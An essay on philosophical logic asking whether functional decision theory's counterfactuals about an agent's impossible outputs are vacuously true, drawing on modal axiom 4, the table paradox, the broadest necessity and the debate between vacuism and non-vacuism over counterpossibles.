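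A model for a modal logic consists of worlds and an accessibility relation between them. □P is true at a world w if P is true at every world accessible from w, and ◊P is true at w if P is true at at least one of them. K and necessitation hold whatever the accessibility relation is, and together they form the weakest of the usual modal logics, also called K. The other axioms correspond to constraints on accessibility. A principle corresponds to a constraint, in the sense given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, if the models that satisfy the constraint are the largest class in which the principle is valid. T corresponds to reflexivity, which means that every world is accessible from itself. Axiom 4 corresponds to transitivity, which means that if v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w.

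S5 adds to S4 the principle that whatever is possible is necessarily possible, which makes accessibility symmetric. Williamson considers S5 the best candidate for the logic of metaphysical necessity. Since S5 contains S4, anything a critic can prove in S4 also holds in S5.

### The objection, premise by premise

The objection seems to have no standard statement and no single author, so the version below is a reconstruction. The closest thing to it in print may be a footnote in which Williamson writes that if possibility obeys S4, impossible worlds "are not even possibly possible". He is discussing the meaning of counterfactuals, not decision theory.

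Take an agent whose function outputs one-boxing, and let A stand for "F(x) is two-boxing".

1. It is a necessary truth that F(x) is one-boxing. So A is impossible: □¬A.
2. What is necessary is necessarily necessary (axiom 4). So □□¬A, □□□¬A, and so on.
3. Therefore A is false at every world that we can get to from the actual one, however many steps of accessibility we take.
4. A counterfactual that begins "If A had been so" can guide a choice only if A is true at some such world.
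5. Therefore no counterfactual about A can guide the agent's choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant the opening claim that A is impossible, and a critic can also derive it. Let N be the conjunction of the arithmetical axioms and definitions used to compute F(x). Logic alone proves N → ¬A. Necessitation then gives □(N → ¬A), and K gives □N → □¬A. So if the axioms and definitions are necessary, the other output is impossible. Kocurek doubts whether "the agent's decision function" refers to the same function at every world, which is a doubt about □N because N includes the definition of F.

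The argument does not apply to causal decision theory (CDT), which only requires the agent to suppose a different physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares have claimed that CDT also involves impossible scenarios, but Schwarz denies this in a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes. When he asks what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines her decision function outputting one-boxing too, so the scenario contains no contradiction. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post replied that David Lewis's theory also has a gap, since it may not be settled which of the worlds with a different act is closest. That difficulty is real but milder, because a causal theorist has many candidate worlds to rank, while a functional agent who wants a world where A is true has none.

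The requirement that there be such a world needs more defence than the critics usually give it, though it is intuitively appealing. In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, an exchange on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, one contributor tries to work out what would follow if first-order logic were algorithmically decidable, which it provably is not. He finds he can reach a verdict "only if there is at least one such possible world to think about".

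It is not obvious how to evaluate a counterfactual whose antecedent is true in no possible world. Some philosophers of language hold that a counterfactual presupposes that its antecedent is possible, and one version of this view implies that the counterfactual is neither true nor false when the presupposition fails. Williamson finds that too drastic. Someone explaining how we can tell that whales aren't fish might say, "If whales were fish, they would behave quite differently." This is a good thing to say even among people who all agree that whales could not have been fish.

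Stalnaker and David Lewis gave the orthodox answer, that the counterfactual is true by default. Williamson explains why it should be true rather than false. Whether B would have been true if A had been true should depend only on which of the worlds where A is true are also worlds where B is true. If A is true in no world, there are no such worlds for any B, so every counterfactual that begins with A has the same truth value. One of them is "If A had been true, A would have been true", which nobody wants to call false, so they are all true.

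### Vacuity without axiom 4

The same result follows from a short proof inside modal logic. Write A > B for "If A had been so, B would have been so", the notation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) takes over from Stalnaker. Besides K and necessitation, the proof needs one assumption about counterfactuals:

□(A → B) → (A > B)

If A could not have been true without B being true, then if A had been true, B would have been true. In logical terms, the *strict implication* □(A → B) entails the counterfactual. We can call this the linking principle. It is hard to fault in ordinary cases. For example, nobody could have had three children without having at least two, so if Ann had had three children, she would have had at least two.

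Now let B be any sentence at all.

1. □¬A. (The other output is impossible.)
2. ¬A → (A → B). (This is a truth of propositional logic, since a material conditional with a false antecedent is true.)
3. □(¬A → (A → B)). (Necessitation, applied to the line above.)
4. □¬A → □(A → B). (K)
5. □(A → B). (From lines 1 and 4.)
6. A > B. (The linking principle.)

If B is "The opaque box is empty", the proof shows that the box would have been empty if F(x) had been two-boxing, but if B is "The opaque box is full", it shows that the box would have been full. The same proof works for any other B, such as "The boxes contain a giraffe".

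The proof uses neither T nor axiom 4. Once a critic has established that A is impossible, she can directly conclude that every counterfactual about A is trivial. Whether A is also necessarily impossible makes no difference, so a philosopher who rejected axiom 4 but accepted the linking principle would have the same problem with FDT as one who accepted both.

Two other derivations of the same conclusion confirm this. The encyclopedia's survey of counterfactual principles defines necessity in terms of counterfactuals, so that A is impossible if and only if A > ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction. It also assumes that if A > B is true and B entails C, then A > C is true. A contradiction entails every C, so if A is impossible, A > C is true for every C. The survey's standing assumptions include reflexivity, which gives axiom T, but not transitivity.

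David Lewis (no relation to C. I. Lewis) gave an argument that uses no modal symbols. Williamson explains it as follows. If A is self-contradictory, then A → B is a theorem of logic for any B. We normally allow deductions inside a supposition, so if A had been so, whatever follows logically from A would have been so too. And if A had been so, A would have been so. Therefore, if A had been so, B would have been so.

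Lewis's argument covers only antecedents that pure logic can refute. Refuting "F(x) is two-boxing" also requires arithmetic and the definition of F. The argument therefore applies to the functional agent only if she may use arithmetic in her deductions while supposing that F(x) is two-boxing. This already caused a problem in the calculator example, where keeping the true sum alongside the false one led to 1 = 0.

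All three derivations thus rely on the impossibility of A and on some principle for inferring counterfactuals from logical consequences. Philosophers who think that some counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are false have to restrict that principle, and many do so by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones.

### What axiom 4 adds

A small model shows what changes when we add axiom 4. Let w be the actual world, and let v and u be two other worlds. Each world is accessible from itself, v is accessible from w, and u is accessible from v. F(x) is one-boxing at w and v, but two-boxing at u, where the opaque box is empty.

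If u is not accessible from w, then A is false at every world accessible from w, so A is impossible at w. But A is possible at v, and v is accessible from w, so A is possibly possible at w. Axiom 4 rules out this combination. To satisfy the axiom, we have to make u accessible from w, but then A is possible at w. To keep A impossible there, we also have to make it false at u.

| Statement | u is not accessible from w | u is accessible from w | u is accessible from w, and A is false at u |
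|---|---|---|---|
| A is impossible, at w | True | False | True |
| A is necessarily impossible, at w | False | False | True |
| "If A, the box would be empty", at w | True by default | True because of u | True by default |
| "If A, the box would be full", at w | True by default | False because of u | True by default |
| "If A, the box would be full", at v | False because of u | False because of u | True by default |

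The left-hand column allows a defender of FDT a reply. She might admit that A is impossible and still evaluate her counterfactuals at u, which is at least possibly possible. Axiom 4 rules this out, but some philosophers reject the axiom for reasons unrelated to decision theory, so the reply is not frivolous.

But it requires more than giving up the axiom. In the left-hand column, where axiom 4 fails, both counterfactuals at w are still true by default, because the table evaluates the closest-world account using only the worlds accessible from w, and u is not one of them. She would have to rewrite the account so that it also covered worlds two steps away. On the rewritten account, "If A, the box would be full" is false at w, as she wants. But A → "The box is full" is true at every world accessible from w, because A is false at all of them. The strict implication is therefore true at w while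 the matching counterfactual is false, so she has given up the linking principle as well.

Axiom 4 also makes the triviality itself necessary. In the left-hand column, "If A, the box would be full" is true by default at w but false at v, so someone at w could say that the sentence is trivial as things stand but might have been false for an interesting reason. Axiom 4 rules out that reply. If the linking principle is necessary, so is the result of the six-line proof, □¬A → (A > B). K then gives □□¬A → □(A > B), and axiom 4 gives □□¬A from □¬A. If "A is impossible" just means A > ⊥, as the encyclopedia defines it, then axiom 4 applied to ¬A becomes (A > ⊥) → □(A > ⊥), which means that if a supposition leads to absurdity, it necessarily does.

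Williamson derives that the triviality is necessary without mentioning axiom 4. He uses K, the principle that "if this and that were so, this would be so", and a substitution principle, which says that two counterfactuals are necessarily equivalent if their antecedents are necessarily equivalent and so are their consequents. But the substitution principle fails in the left-hand column. A and "1 = 0" are both false at w and at v, so they are necessarily equivalent from the standpoint of w. At v, however, "If A, the box would be full" is false, while "If 1 had equalled 0, the box would have been full" is true by default. Assuming the substitution principle therefore adds part of what assuming axiom 4 would add.

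An agent choosing between boxes has little reason to care whether the triviality is necessary, because she evaluates her options from her own world, where the counterfactuals about them are already trivial. An updateless agent may care. In Dai's coin-flip case, suppose that her function tells her to pay on heads, and let A now be the impossible claim that it tells her to refuse. After seeing heads, she might reason, "If the coin had landed tails, then if my function had said to refuse on heads, the predictor would have given me nothing." The outer counterfactual takes us to a possible world where the coin lands tails, and we evaluate the inner one there. Since A is impossible at the heads world, it is false at the tails world, but it may still be possible there. To rule that out, the critic needs axiom 4 or an assumption with the same effect.

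The critic can also get the same result without axiom 4. Suppose she counts arithmetic and the definition of F among the theorems of her system, as she may well do if she thinks that mathematics is beyond doubt. Then ¬A is a theorem, and repeated use of necessitation gives □¬A, □□¬A, and so on. In terms of the model, she has stipulated that arithmetic is true at every world, so F(x) cannot be two-boxing at u, whether or not u is accessible from w. She needs axiom 4 only against an opponent who agrees that arithmetic is necessary but thinks that it might not have been necessary. It would be odd to believe this about 6288 + 1048 = 7336, since the calculation involves nothing that varies from world to world.

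### Useless or contradictory?

The proof of vacuity doesn't show that a theory which supposes the impossible contradicts itself. In the right-hand column of the table, accessibility is reflexive and transitive, so all of S4 holds, and every counterfactual about A is true by default. These claims are consistent because they are all true in the same model.

"If A, the box would be full" and "If A, the box would be empty" are both true in that model, but no box in it is both full and empty. Concluding that the box is full would also require A to be true, and A is false.

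The two sentences seem to conflict because they do conflict when the antecedent is possible, as Williamson proves. If A would lead to both B and ¬B, it would lead to the contradiction "B and ¬B". Nothing possible would lead to something impossible, so A is impossible. On the orthodox view, then, a pair of opposite verdicts about the box only confirms that F(x) could not have been two-boxing.

Vacuously true counterfactuals are still no use for making a choice. Consider an agent whose function in fact outputs two-boxing. On the orthodox view, it is true that one-boxing would have brought her $1,000,000, and also true that it would have brought her nothing. Since both are true, she cannot tell which figure to compare with the value of two-boxing.

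The orthodox view causes a problem for expected-utility sums if we weight each payoff by the probability of the relevant counterfactual, as causal decision theorists in the tradition of Gibbard and Harper do. If the agent whose function outputs one-boxing is certain that it does, and accepts the orthodox view, then she is certain both that the box would have been full if F(x) had been two-boxing and that it would have been empty. The full-box and empty-box payoffs for two-boxing therefore each get a weight of 1.

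- One-boxing, the actual output: $990,000, as before
- Two-boxing, the impossible output: 1 × $1,001,000 + 1 × $1,000 = $1,002,000

The second total is more than anyone could win in this game because its weights for a full and an empty box add up to 2, when these probabilities should add up to 1. If her function had the opposite output, the mistake would favour one-boxing, at $1,000,000 against $11,000. So whichever output she is certain of, the other one gets the higher total.

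To get a literal contradiction, we have to add a counterfactual that isn't vacuous. FDT's defenders want to say that if F(x) had been two-boxing, it would be false that the box would probably have been full. If we assume the predictor never errs, we can drop "probably", and their claim becomes ¬(A > "The box is full"). But if A is impossible, K makes it strictly imply that the box is full, and the linking principle turns this into A > "The box is full", which their claim negates.

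It is therefore contradictory to accept S4 and the linking principle while holding that A is impossible and that some counterfactual about A is false. Dropping axiom 4 does not remove the contradiction. Unless one revises K or propositional logic, one has to reject the linking principle, the impossibility of A or the falsity of the counterfactual. FDT requires the counterfactual to be false, and its founders insist that A is impossible. However, they have not committed themselves to the linking principle, so the argument shows that they reject the orthodox theory of counterfactuals, not that they are inconsistent.

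### The charge of incoherence

S4 does not appear in the best-known attacks on logical counterfactuals. Bentham's Bulldog considers a predictor whose algorithm resembles the agent's without being identical to it. He asks whether the predictor's algorithm would have output two-boxing in the impossible world where the agent's did, and answers that there is clearly no fact of the matter. This differs from the complaint that such counterfactuals are vacuous. On the orthodox view, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true by default, so it is true both that the predictor's algorithm would have output two-boxing and that it would not have. A critic cannot make both complaints about the same counterfactual, because a sentence that is true by default has a truth value.

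The researcher Jessica Taylor argued in 2020 that logical counterfactuals are incoherent. She imagines a robot that reads its own source code, chooses act X over act Y, and later runs the code and finds that it returns X. The robot remembers feeling that it could have chosen Y. To accept that feeling as accurate, it has to believe in a possible world where the same code, given the same observations, returns Y. But the code's output for those observations is fixed by computation, so the supposed possible world is logically incoherent. Taylor concludes that no satisfactory account of such worlds exists and that, in a sense, none could, because anyone who reasons about them for long enough will reach a contradiction.

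She argues for this last step from the principle of explosion. If we suppose that the code returns Y, we can still prove that it returns X by working through the code, without watching the robot.

One reader replied that hypothetical situations are inconsistent only with what actually happened, and are not incoherent in themselves. People entertain them all the time without trouble, he said, because they keep them in a sandbox, away from their beliefs about the real world. This is true of ordinary hypotheticals. If I imagine that it rained yesterday, I will find no contradiction until I bring in my memory of a dry day. Taylor answered that the robot's case is different because the contradiction arises inside the sandbox. The code is part of what the robot is imagining, and the robot needs only the code to derive X.

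The same reader objected that Taylor was assuming a great deal: determinism, an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code, and hypotheticals imagined in full detail. She replied that people have the best reason to want logical counterfactuals under these conditions. An agent that doesn't know its code can suppose that the code is different, which is possible. But he had a point about detail, because the robot gets into trouble only when it traces the code far enough to derive X. Taylor accepted something close to this when she said that an agent which gains computing power must at some point stop believing in these counterfactuals, or its reasoning will explode. A slower agent could keep using them, but Taylor thought this only showed how little they depend on the facts.

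Taylor's argument and the proof of vacuity both use explosion, which appears in the second line of the proof as the single sentence ¬A → (A → B). Both also depend on the assumption that everything which refutes A stays available while we are supposing A. Another contributor to the discussion questioned that assumption and preferred Pearl's approach, in which we remove the facts that conflict with a supposition before we reason from it. For the robot, this would mean deleting whatever lets it work out that its code returns X.

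He admitted that different deletions can lead to different conclusions about what would have happened. He was happy to treat this as design freedom, as an engineer might, but expected it to bother philosophers who want a single correct answer.

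## Could an impossible output still be possibly possible?

The most direct answer to the objection is to deny axiom 4. A functional agent who did so could agree that a different output of F is impossible but hold that it is possible from the standpoint of some other possible world, as in the three-world model. Yagisawa (2017), in *S4 to 5D*, notes that the axiom is widely accepted but calls the argument against it powerful. That argument concerns what a bicycle or a table could have been made of, not algorithms. Chandler (1976) introduced it in *Plantinga and the Contingently Possible*.

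### A table with different parts

Suppose a carpenter builds a table from 100 wooden parts. If he had used one different peg, he would still have built that very table. But if he had used 100 entirely different parts, he would have built another table, however similar it looked. These judgments are about the table's origin, not its later repairs. Chandler accepts that a bicycle can survive the gradual replacement of all its parts, but denies that it could have been built from entirely different ones.

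Suppose the limit is 10. Whatever 100 parts the carpenter used, he could have built the same table with up to 10 of them different, but no more. We can now compare three worlds.

- At w, the actual world, he uses parts 1 to 100.
- At v, he uses substitutes for parts 1 to 10. This is 10 changes from w, so v is possible from w.
- At u, he uses substitutes for parts 1 to 20. This is 10 changes from v but 20 from w, so u is possible from v and impossible from w.

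Let P be "The carpenter built this table with substitutes for parts 1 to 20." P is impossible because it exceeds the limit on substitutes. But if he had built the table as he does in world v, P would have been possible. So P is possibly possible but not possible, and axiom 4 fails. We can repeat the argument with more substitutes.

| Parts replaced | Steps needed from the actual world | Status at the actual world |
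|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Possible |
| 20 | 2 | Impossible, but possibly possible |
| 30 | 3 | Not even possibly possible |
| 100 | 10 | Possible only at the tenth step |

If axiom 4 held, anything possible in ten steps would be possible in one, so the carpenter could have built this table without any of its actual parts. *Two Modal Paradoxes and Their Solutions* (Ren, 1994) calls this puzzle "Chisholm's Paradox". In the logic S5, a contradiction follows from two attractive principles, that a thing's original matter is essential to it and that small changes in that matter are tolerable.

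The limit is unlikely to be exactly 10, or any other exact number. Salmon (1989) argues in *The Logic of What Might Have Been* that this doesn't matter. Even if the boundary is vague, there will be some collection of parts that the table only just could not have been made from. It is true that making the table from those parts is impossible, but it is not true that doing so is necessarily impossible, so axiom 4 leads from a truth to something that is not true.

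### Ways to keep the axiom

One can save the axiom by denying either judgment about the table. Roderick Chisholm held that the table could not have had even one different part, and that we speak loosely when we say otherwise. Penelope Mackie held that the table could have had a very different origin, and that "it could not have" expresses only a restricted kind of impossibility. Both views are consistent, but each denies something most people would say about tables.

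David Lewis thought that Salmon had conceded the point by accepting a world where the table has 20 substitute parts, and he saw no reason not to count that world as a possibility. "Accessible or not, they're still worlds," he wrote. He compared excluding such worlds to saying that there are no such things if we ignore the ones that exist. Salmon replies that a world is a complete way for things to be, and that things could not have been some of these ways. On his definition, a world is accessible from a world w if everything true there is possible at w. The facts about what is possible at w therefore determine which worlds are accessible from it, without a separate restriction.

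Another reply uses Lewis's counterpart theory, on which a table exists at only one world and "it could have been different" means that some sufficiently similar table at another world is different. Similarity decreases over a long series, so the table at u can be a counterpart of the one at v without being a counterpart of ours. In 1989 Salmon accepted that this approach could keep S5, but with considerable drawbacks. By 2024, in *Alethic modalities*, Salmón (he now spells his name with an accent) held that it does not support even S4.

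Robert Stalnaker suggested a different difficulty to Chandler. From our standpoint, anything the carpenter builds with the 20 substitutes is a different table. So there is a possible world where he builds that other table, with exactly the parts and arrangement that our table has at u. The difficulty is to explain how the same procedure can produce two different tables. Chandler suggests that u and this other world may be one world described in two ways, or that they may differ only in how they are related to the actual world. Both answers are uncomfortable, but so are the strict and lax views. Saul Kripke, who introduced the accessibility relation in its modern form, told Salmón in a 1987 letter that he was "getting closer" to accepting Salmón's solution.

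### Is there a slightly different arithmetic?

Even if Chandler and Salmon are right that axiom 4 fails for tables, the functional agent still needs it to fail for one particular sentence, A, which is again "F(x) is two-boxing". Her critic uses the axiom only to infer "A is necessarily impossible" from "A is impossible", and that step could be sound even if the same step fails for tables.

The argument about tables depends on small changes that add up. At v the table has ten new parts, which explain why ten more are possible there. Nothing similar happens with F. If A is impossible at w, then F(x) is one-boxing at every world accessible from w, including v. So v would have the same arithmetic and the same F as w, yet it would be possible at v, but not at w, for F(x) to be two-boxing. We would want to know what about v makes the difference. A different carpenter, or even different laws of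 physics, would not explain it, since the calculation of F(x) does not use facts about either.

No wrong answer is closer to being possible than any other. The sum 6288 + 1048 is 7336. Although 7337 is off by only one, nobody thinks the sum could have been 7337 but not 7400.

Programs look more promising, because people build them and we still count a program as the same one after small changes. Suppose an agent's program has 100 lines and would have been the same program with up to 10 of them different. A version that differs in 20 lines may two-box, and it would be impossible, but possibly possible, for the agent's program to be that version. But two-boxing would rarely require so large a change. If the last line tells the program to print "one-box", changing that line alone makes it print "two-box", which is well within the limit. Two-boxing is then simply possible for the program, and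 axiom 4 doesn't rule it out. However, the edited program computes a different function, since changing any of a function's values makes it a different function, and FDT's counterfactuals concern the function that the agent actually computes.

Williamson's *Modal Science* has an example that separates the two questions. Let n be a name for the number of planets that are in fact inhabited. There could have been fewer than n inhabited planets. But if n is at least 2, he says, there is no objective possibility of any kind (that is, concerning how things could have been, rather than what somebody knows or ought to do) that n is less than 2. Similarly, an agent could have computed a function other than F even if there is no sense in which F could have had a different value.

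Salmon thinks some things never become possible, however many steps we take. For example, he says that a world where he is a Visa credit card account is not possible, possibly possible, or possible at any later step. His examples don't include a false sum, but by 2024 he was treating mathematical necessity as stricter than metaphysical necessity, so that every metaphysically possible world obeys the laws of mathematics. His case against axiom 4 gives an FDT defender no reason to expect F to behave differently two steps away.

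### If mathematics were contingent

Some philosophers think that parts of mathematics might have been otherwise. Hartry Field argued that numbers do not exist, though there is no conceptual contradiction in supposing that they do. His view would not help the agent much, because it lets possible worlds differ in whether numbers exist, and adding numbers to a world does not make its sums come out differently.

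A more recent debate is about whether there could have been more sets than there are. Cantor's continuum hypothesis says that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. The accepted axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. Paul Cohen's method of forcing lets a set theorist start with any universe of sets and describe a larger one, which contains additional sets of natural numbers. Some philosophers take this description literally and hold that there could have been more such sets. The continuum hypothesis might then be true as things stand but false if there had been more sets, or the other way round.

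Bacon (2023), in *Mathematical Modality*, finds this picture attractive but shows that anyone who accepts it has to give up S5 for the broadest kind of necessity, because some truths could turn out to be possibly impossible. They can keep axiom 4 but must reject Brouwer's principle, that whatever is true is necessarily possible, which belongs to S5 but not to S4. Bacon also points out that on the same minimal assumptions, arithmetic is neither indeterminate nor contingent, though a few authors have suspected that it might be. An agent could then ask in the ordinary way what would have followed if the continuum hypothesis had been false. She still could not ask in that way what would have followed if her own output had been different, because a finite calculation settles F(x), as it settles 6288 + 1048.

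But if arithmetic were contingent, A would be true at some possible world, and she could use the closest-world account unchanged. A predictor who ran F correctly at that world would get two-boxing, as FDT requires. She would have no reason to deny axiom 4, since A would be possible, not merely possibly possible. She would still have to say which worlds with different arithmetic are closest to ours, and so how many other sums change along with F(x). She faced the same question when drawing arrows.

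### Why the broadest necessity obeys axiom 4

A critic who doubts that axiom 4 holds for tables can also use a stronger kind of necessity for which it does hold, drawing on an observation of Williamson's that Salmon reports. A statement is *strongly necessary* if it is necessary, necessarily necessary, and so on without end. In the model, this means that it is true at every world reachable in a finite number of steps. Adding one more step to a finite chain gives another finite chain, so whatever is strongly necessary is strongly necessarily so. "This table has at least 90 of its actual parts" is necessary but not strongly necessary, because it is false at some world two steps away. "F(x) is one-boxing" seems to be strongly necessary, and if so, the critic can restate her objection without assuming axiom 4 for ordinary necessity.

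Williamson derives axiom 4 from his definition of metaphysical possibility, which counts a statement as metaphysically possible if it has at least one kind of objective possibility. He also assumes that we can combine kinds of objective possibility, so that "could have been practically possible", for example, is itself a kind of objective possibility. Whatever is possibly possible then has an objective possibility of some kind, so by the definition it is possible, which is what axiom 4 states. To get S5 he needs a further assumption, that the reverse of any objective accessibility relation is also an objective accessibility relation, and he admits that the case for this is less clear.

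On this definition, the table with 20 substitutes cannot be both impossible and possibly possible, so the account of its parts must be wrong somewhere. Williamson does not choose between the strict view, the lax view and various compromises. He grants that Salmon's argument may be sound for some narrower kind of possibility. Salmon concedes that the broadest kind obeys at least S4 and apparently S5, and denies only that it is metaphysical possibility. Much of the dispute is therefore over which kind of possibility should be called "metaphysical", and neither side's answer makes a different value of F possible.

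In *The Broadest Necessity*, Bacon (2017) proves that there is a broadest necessity. He works in higher-order logic, which can generalize about operators such as "it is necessary that" as well as about objects. Roughly, an operator counts as a necessity if it applies to a tautology, and does so necessarily in every candidate sense of "necessarily". He shows from this that applying a necessity twice also gives a necessity. The broadest necessity implies every necessity, so whatever is necessary in the broadest sense is necessarily necessary in that sense, which is axiom 4. The proof relies on Booleanism, the assumption that swapping sentences that are equivalent in propositional logic never changes the truth of what we say with them. Somebody who distinguishes propositions more finely could object, but *A Theory of Necessities* (2022) develops a version that is neutral about how finely to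 distinguish them, and the broadest necessities still obey S4. Bacon has tentative doubts about S5, and shows that his system is consistent with the logic of the broadest necessity being exactly S4.

Logicians sometimes use "necessary" in another sense, to mean that logic alone guarantees a statement. In *Which Modal Logic is the Right One?*, Burgess (1999) leaves the logic of "could not have been otherwise" to metaphysicians and distinguishes two notions of logical necessity. A statement is *valid* if it is true by its form alone, so that no interpretation makes it false, and *demonstrable* if we can in principle recognize it as true by logical reasoning. He argues that S5 is the right logic for validity. For demonstrability, he holds that S4 is sound, but whether it is also complete remains open.

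Axiom 4 is plausible for both validity and demonstrability. If a statement is valid, so is every other statement of the same form, and the claim that it is valid is therefore also true by its form. If we have demonstrated a statement, we can check the demonstration, which demonstrates that the statement is demonstrable. The argument for demonstrability relies on Burgess's assumption that we can always tell whether something is a demonstration. The same argument carries over to provability within a standard formal system of arithmetic, though such a system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true.

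These logical notions suit the critic less well than they first appear to. "6288 + 1048 = 7336" is not true by its form alone, since it becomes false if "+" means multiplication. So in the sense of validity, a different sum is possible at the first step, and so is a different value of F. But that possibility depends on changing what the symbols mean, while the agent wants to know what would follow if F, with its definition understood in the usual way, returned two-boxing. If we instead count ordinary arithmetic as part of logic, the true value of F(x) is demonstrable and demonstrably so, since anyone can run the calculation and check it.

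### What a second step would be worth

Even if F(x) were two-boxing in some world u two steps away, the closest-world account would exclude u, because u is not possible from the agent's own world.

The table example raises the same problem. Suppose each of the 20 substitute parts weighs a kilogram more than the part it replaces. "If the carpenter had built this table with those substitutes, it would have weighed 20 kilograms more" sounds true, and "it would have weighed less" sounds false. On the standard account, both are true by default. So someone who accepts the argument against axiom 4 has a reason, independent of decision theory, to extend the account.

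In the table case, nested conditionals avoid the extension: "If he had used the first ten substitutes, then if he had used the next ten as well, the table would have weighed 20 kilograms more." This works because the outer conditional takes us to v, and u is possible from there. But a functional agent has nothing to put in the outer conditional. She would need a possible change to her situation that makes a different value of F possible, and the answer could depend on which change she chose. If the change also removed the predictor and left the opaque box full, two-boxing would seem to be worth $1,001,000, whereas it would usually bring $1,000 if the predictor stayed.

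Chandler, who first made the case against axiom 4, gives another reason for caution. He suspects that we cannot suppose something impossible and then ask what would have been possible. We can reach the table with 20 substitutes by supposing that the carpenter used 10, which is possible. To reach the table with 30, we would have to suppose that the carpenter used 20, which is impossible. An agent who evaluates two-boxing has to suppose the impossible output itself, so if Chandler is right, she cannot carry out the evaluation.

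She could reply by letting counterfactuals depend directly on inaccessible worlds, but she would then have to give up the linking principle. That alone blocks the proof that her counterfactuals are trivial, whether or not axiom 4 is true. And once a counterfactual can depend on a world that isn't possible, it is hard to see why that world should have to be possibly possible. Some of Salmon's worlds are not possible at any number of steps, and a world where F(x) is two-boxing could be one of them.

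## Can a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent be false?

An agent who lets impossible worlds settle her counterfactuals takes a side in a dispute older than FDT. *Vacuism* is the view that all counterpossibles are true by default, and *non-vacuism* is the view that some of them are false. An example that goes back to Daniel Nolan's *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach* (1997) shows why non-vacuism is attractive. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that he had squared the circle, i.e. constructed with ruler and compass a square of exactly the same area as a given circle. Nobody can do this. Now compare:

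- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared.

It seems false that the children would have cared, because they had never heard of Hobbes and had more serious worries. A vacuist has to say that both counterfactuals are true, the one that they would have cared and the one that they would not have. FDT needs the same kind of contrast between the claim that a box would be empty and the claim that it would be full.

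Some nominalists face the same problem as FDT. Nominalists deny that numbers exist, but many want to keep using mathematics in science. Williamson explains that one strategy is to ask what would be true if numbers existed and the physical world were just as it is, and then to believe whatever the answer implies about the physical world. But some nominalists think numbers could not have existed, so if vacuism is right, they must accept both that a given bridge would stand under those conditions and that it would collapse.

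### Why a vacuist treats them all alike

Williamson's semantic argument assumes that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on the *intensions* of its two parts, where a sentence's intension is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. We can then replace either part with any sentence that has the same intension without changing the truth value of the whole. "Hobbes squared the circle" and "6288 + 1048 = 7337" both have the empty set as their intension, as does "F(x) is two-boxing" if F(x) is in fact one-boxing. So whatever would have been true if Hobbes had squared the circle would also have been true if the sum had been 7337. Williamson argued earlier that the consequent cannot matter when the antecedent is true at no world. Together, these points imply that all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents have the same truth value, and so all are true.

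Williamson argues that only intensions matter because counterfactuals are normally about the world, not about how we describe it. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus. Suppose the Moon would explode if Hesperus did. Then it would also explode if Phosphorus did, even if some people don't know that these are the same planet. Brogaard and Salerno, whose *Remarks on Counterpossibles* (2013) is his main target, deny that we can always swap names for the same thing. Williamson answers that they offer no convincing example with a possible antecedent, and that it would be strange for a conditional to start depending on our choice of words just when its antecedent is impossible.

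But as Williamson points out in a footnote, an operator can treat two names of one planet alike and still distinguish between sentences that are true at exactly the same possible worlds. The planet example therefore doesn't show that intensions are enough. Squaring a circle and adding two numbers are different subjects, however we describe them. A non-vacuist can therefore say that counterfactuals are about the world but sensitive to differences that sets of possible worlds don't capture.

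Williamson also appeals to the strength of the standard logic, which allows us to reason freely inside a supposition. Brogaard and Salerno keep all the usual rules for possible antecedents but give up some for impossible ones. Williamson thinks we need very good evidence to replace a simple theory with a patched one. Non-vacuists can answer that they lose nothing where the antecedent is possible. Rohan French supported this answer in 2024 with a translation that turns every theorem of the vacuist logic into a theorem of a non-vacuist one, as Huang and Wen report in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

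This is less reassuring for a functional agent, because she has to know that her antecedent is possible before she can use a rule that holds only for possible antecedents. She is deliberating because she doesn't yet know which of her outputs is possible, so she can't be sure that the rule applies to any of her options.

Vacuists can accept that counterpossibles are informative, although critics often accuse them of denying it. On their view, "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true, but Andrew Wiles could not have used it to shorten his proof, because nobody could have known it without already having a proof. Someone who hears it from a trustworthy mathematician learns that the theorem is true. In the same way, an agent could learn from "If F(x) had been two-boxing, 2 + 2 would have been 5" that F(x) is not two-boxing. This tells her what she is going to do, but not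 what two-boxing would have been worth, which is what she wanted to know.

### Proofs by contradiction

Mathematicians regularly suppose things that turn out to be impossible, and Williamson considers this the best evidence for vacuism. To prove that there is no largest prime, for example, they suppose that p is the largest and let p! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p.

1. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because every prime would divide p! and so none would divide p! + 1.
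2. If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be composite, because it is larger than p.
3. So if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be both prime and composite.

It is absurd that p! + 1 is both prime and composite, so there is no largest prime. Each line of this proof is a counterpossible that mathematicians accept, and a good theory should make it true. But the non-vacuist wants to evaluate counterpossibles at worlds where some consequences of a supposition fail. At such a world, p might be the largest prime without p! + 1 being both prime and composite.

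Schwarz uses the same practice to criticize FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He says that if FDT had recommended two-boxing, the second box would have contained a round square, because anything follows from a false mathematical supposition.

Williamson also gave a shorter example, arguing that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps 0 would be 1. Brogaard and Salerno object that this does not establish what is true at the nearest impossible world where 5 + 7 is 13. But the same objection would apply to the proof about primes, and as Williamson says, no mathematician has ever supplemented such a proof with remarks about the closeness of impossible worlds.

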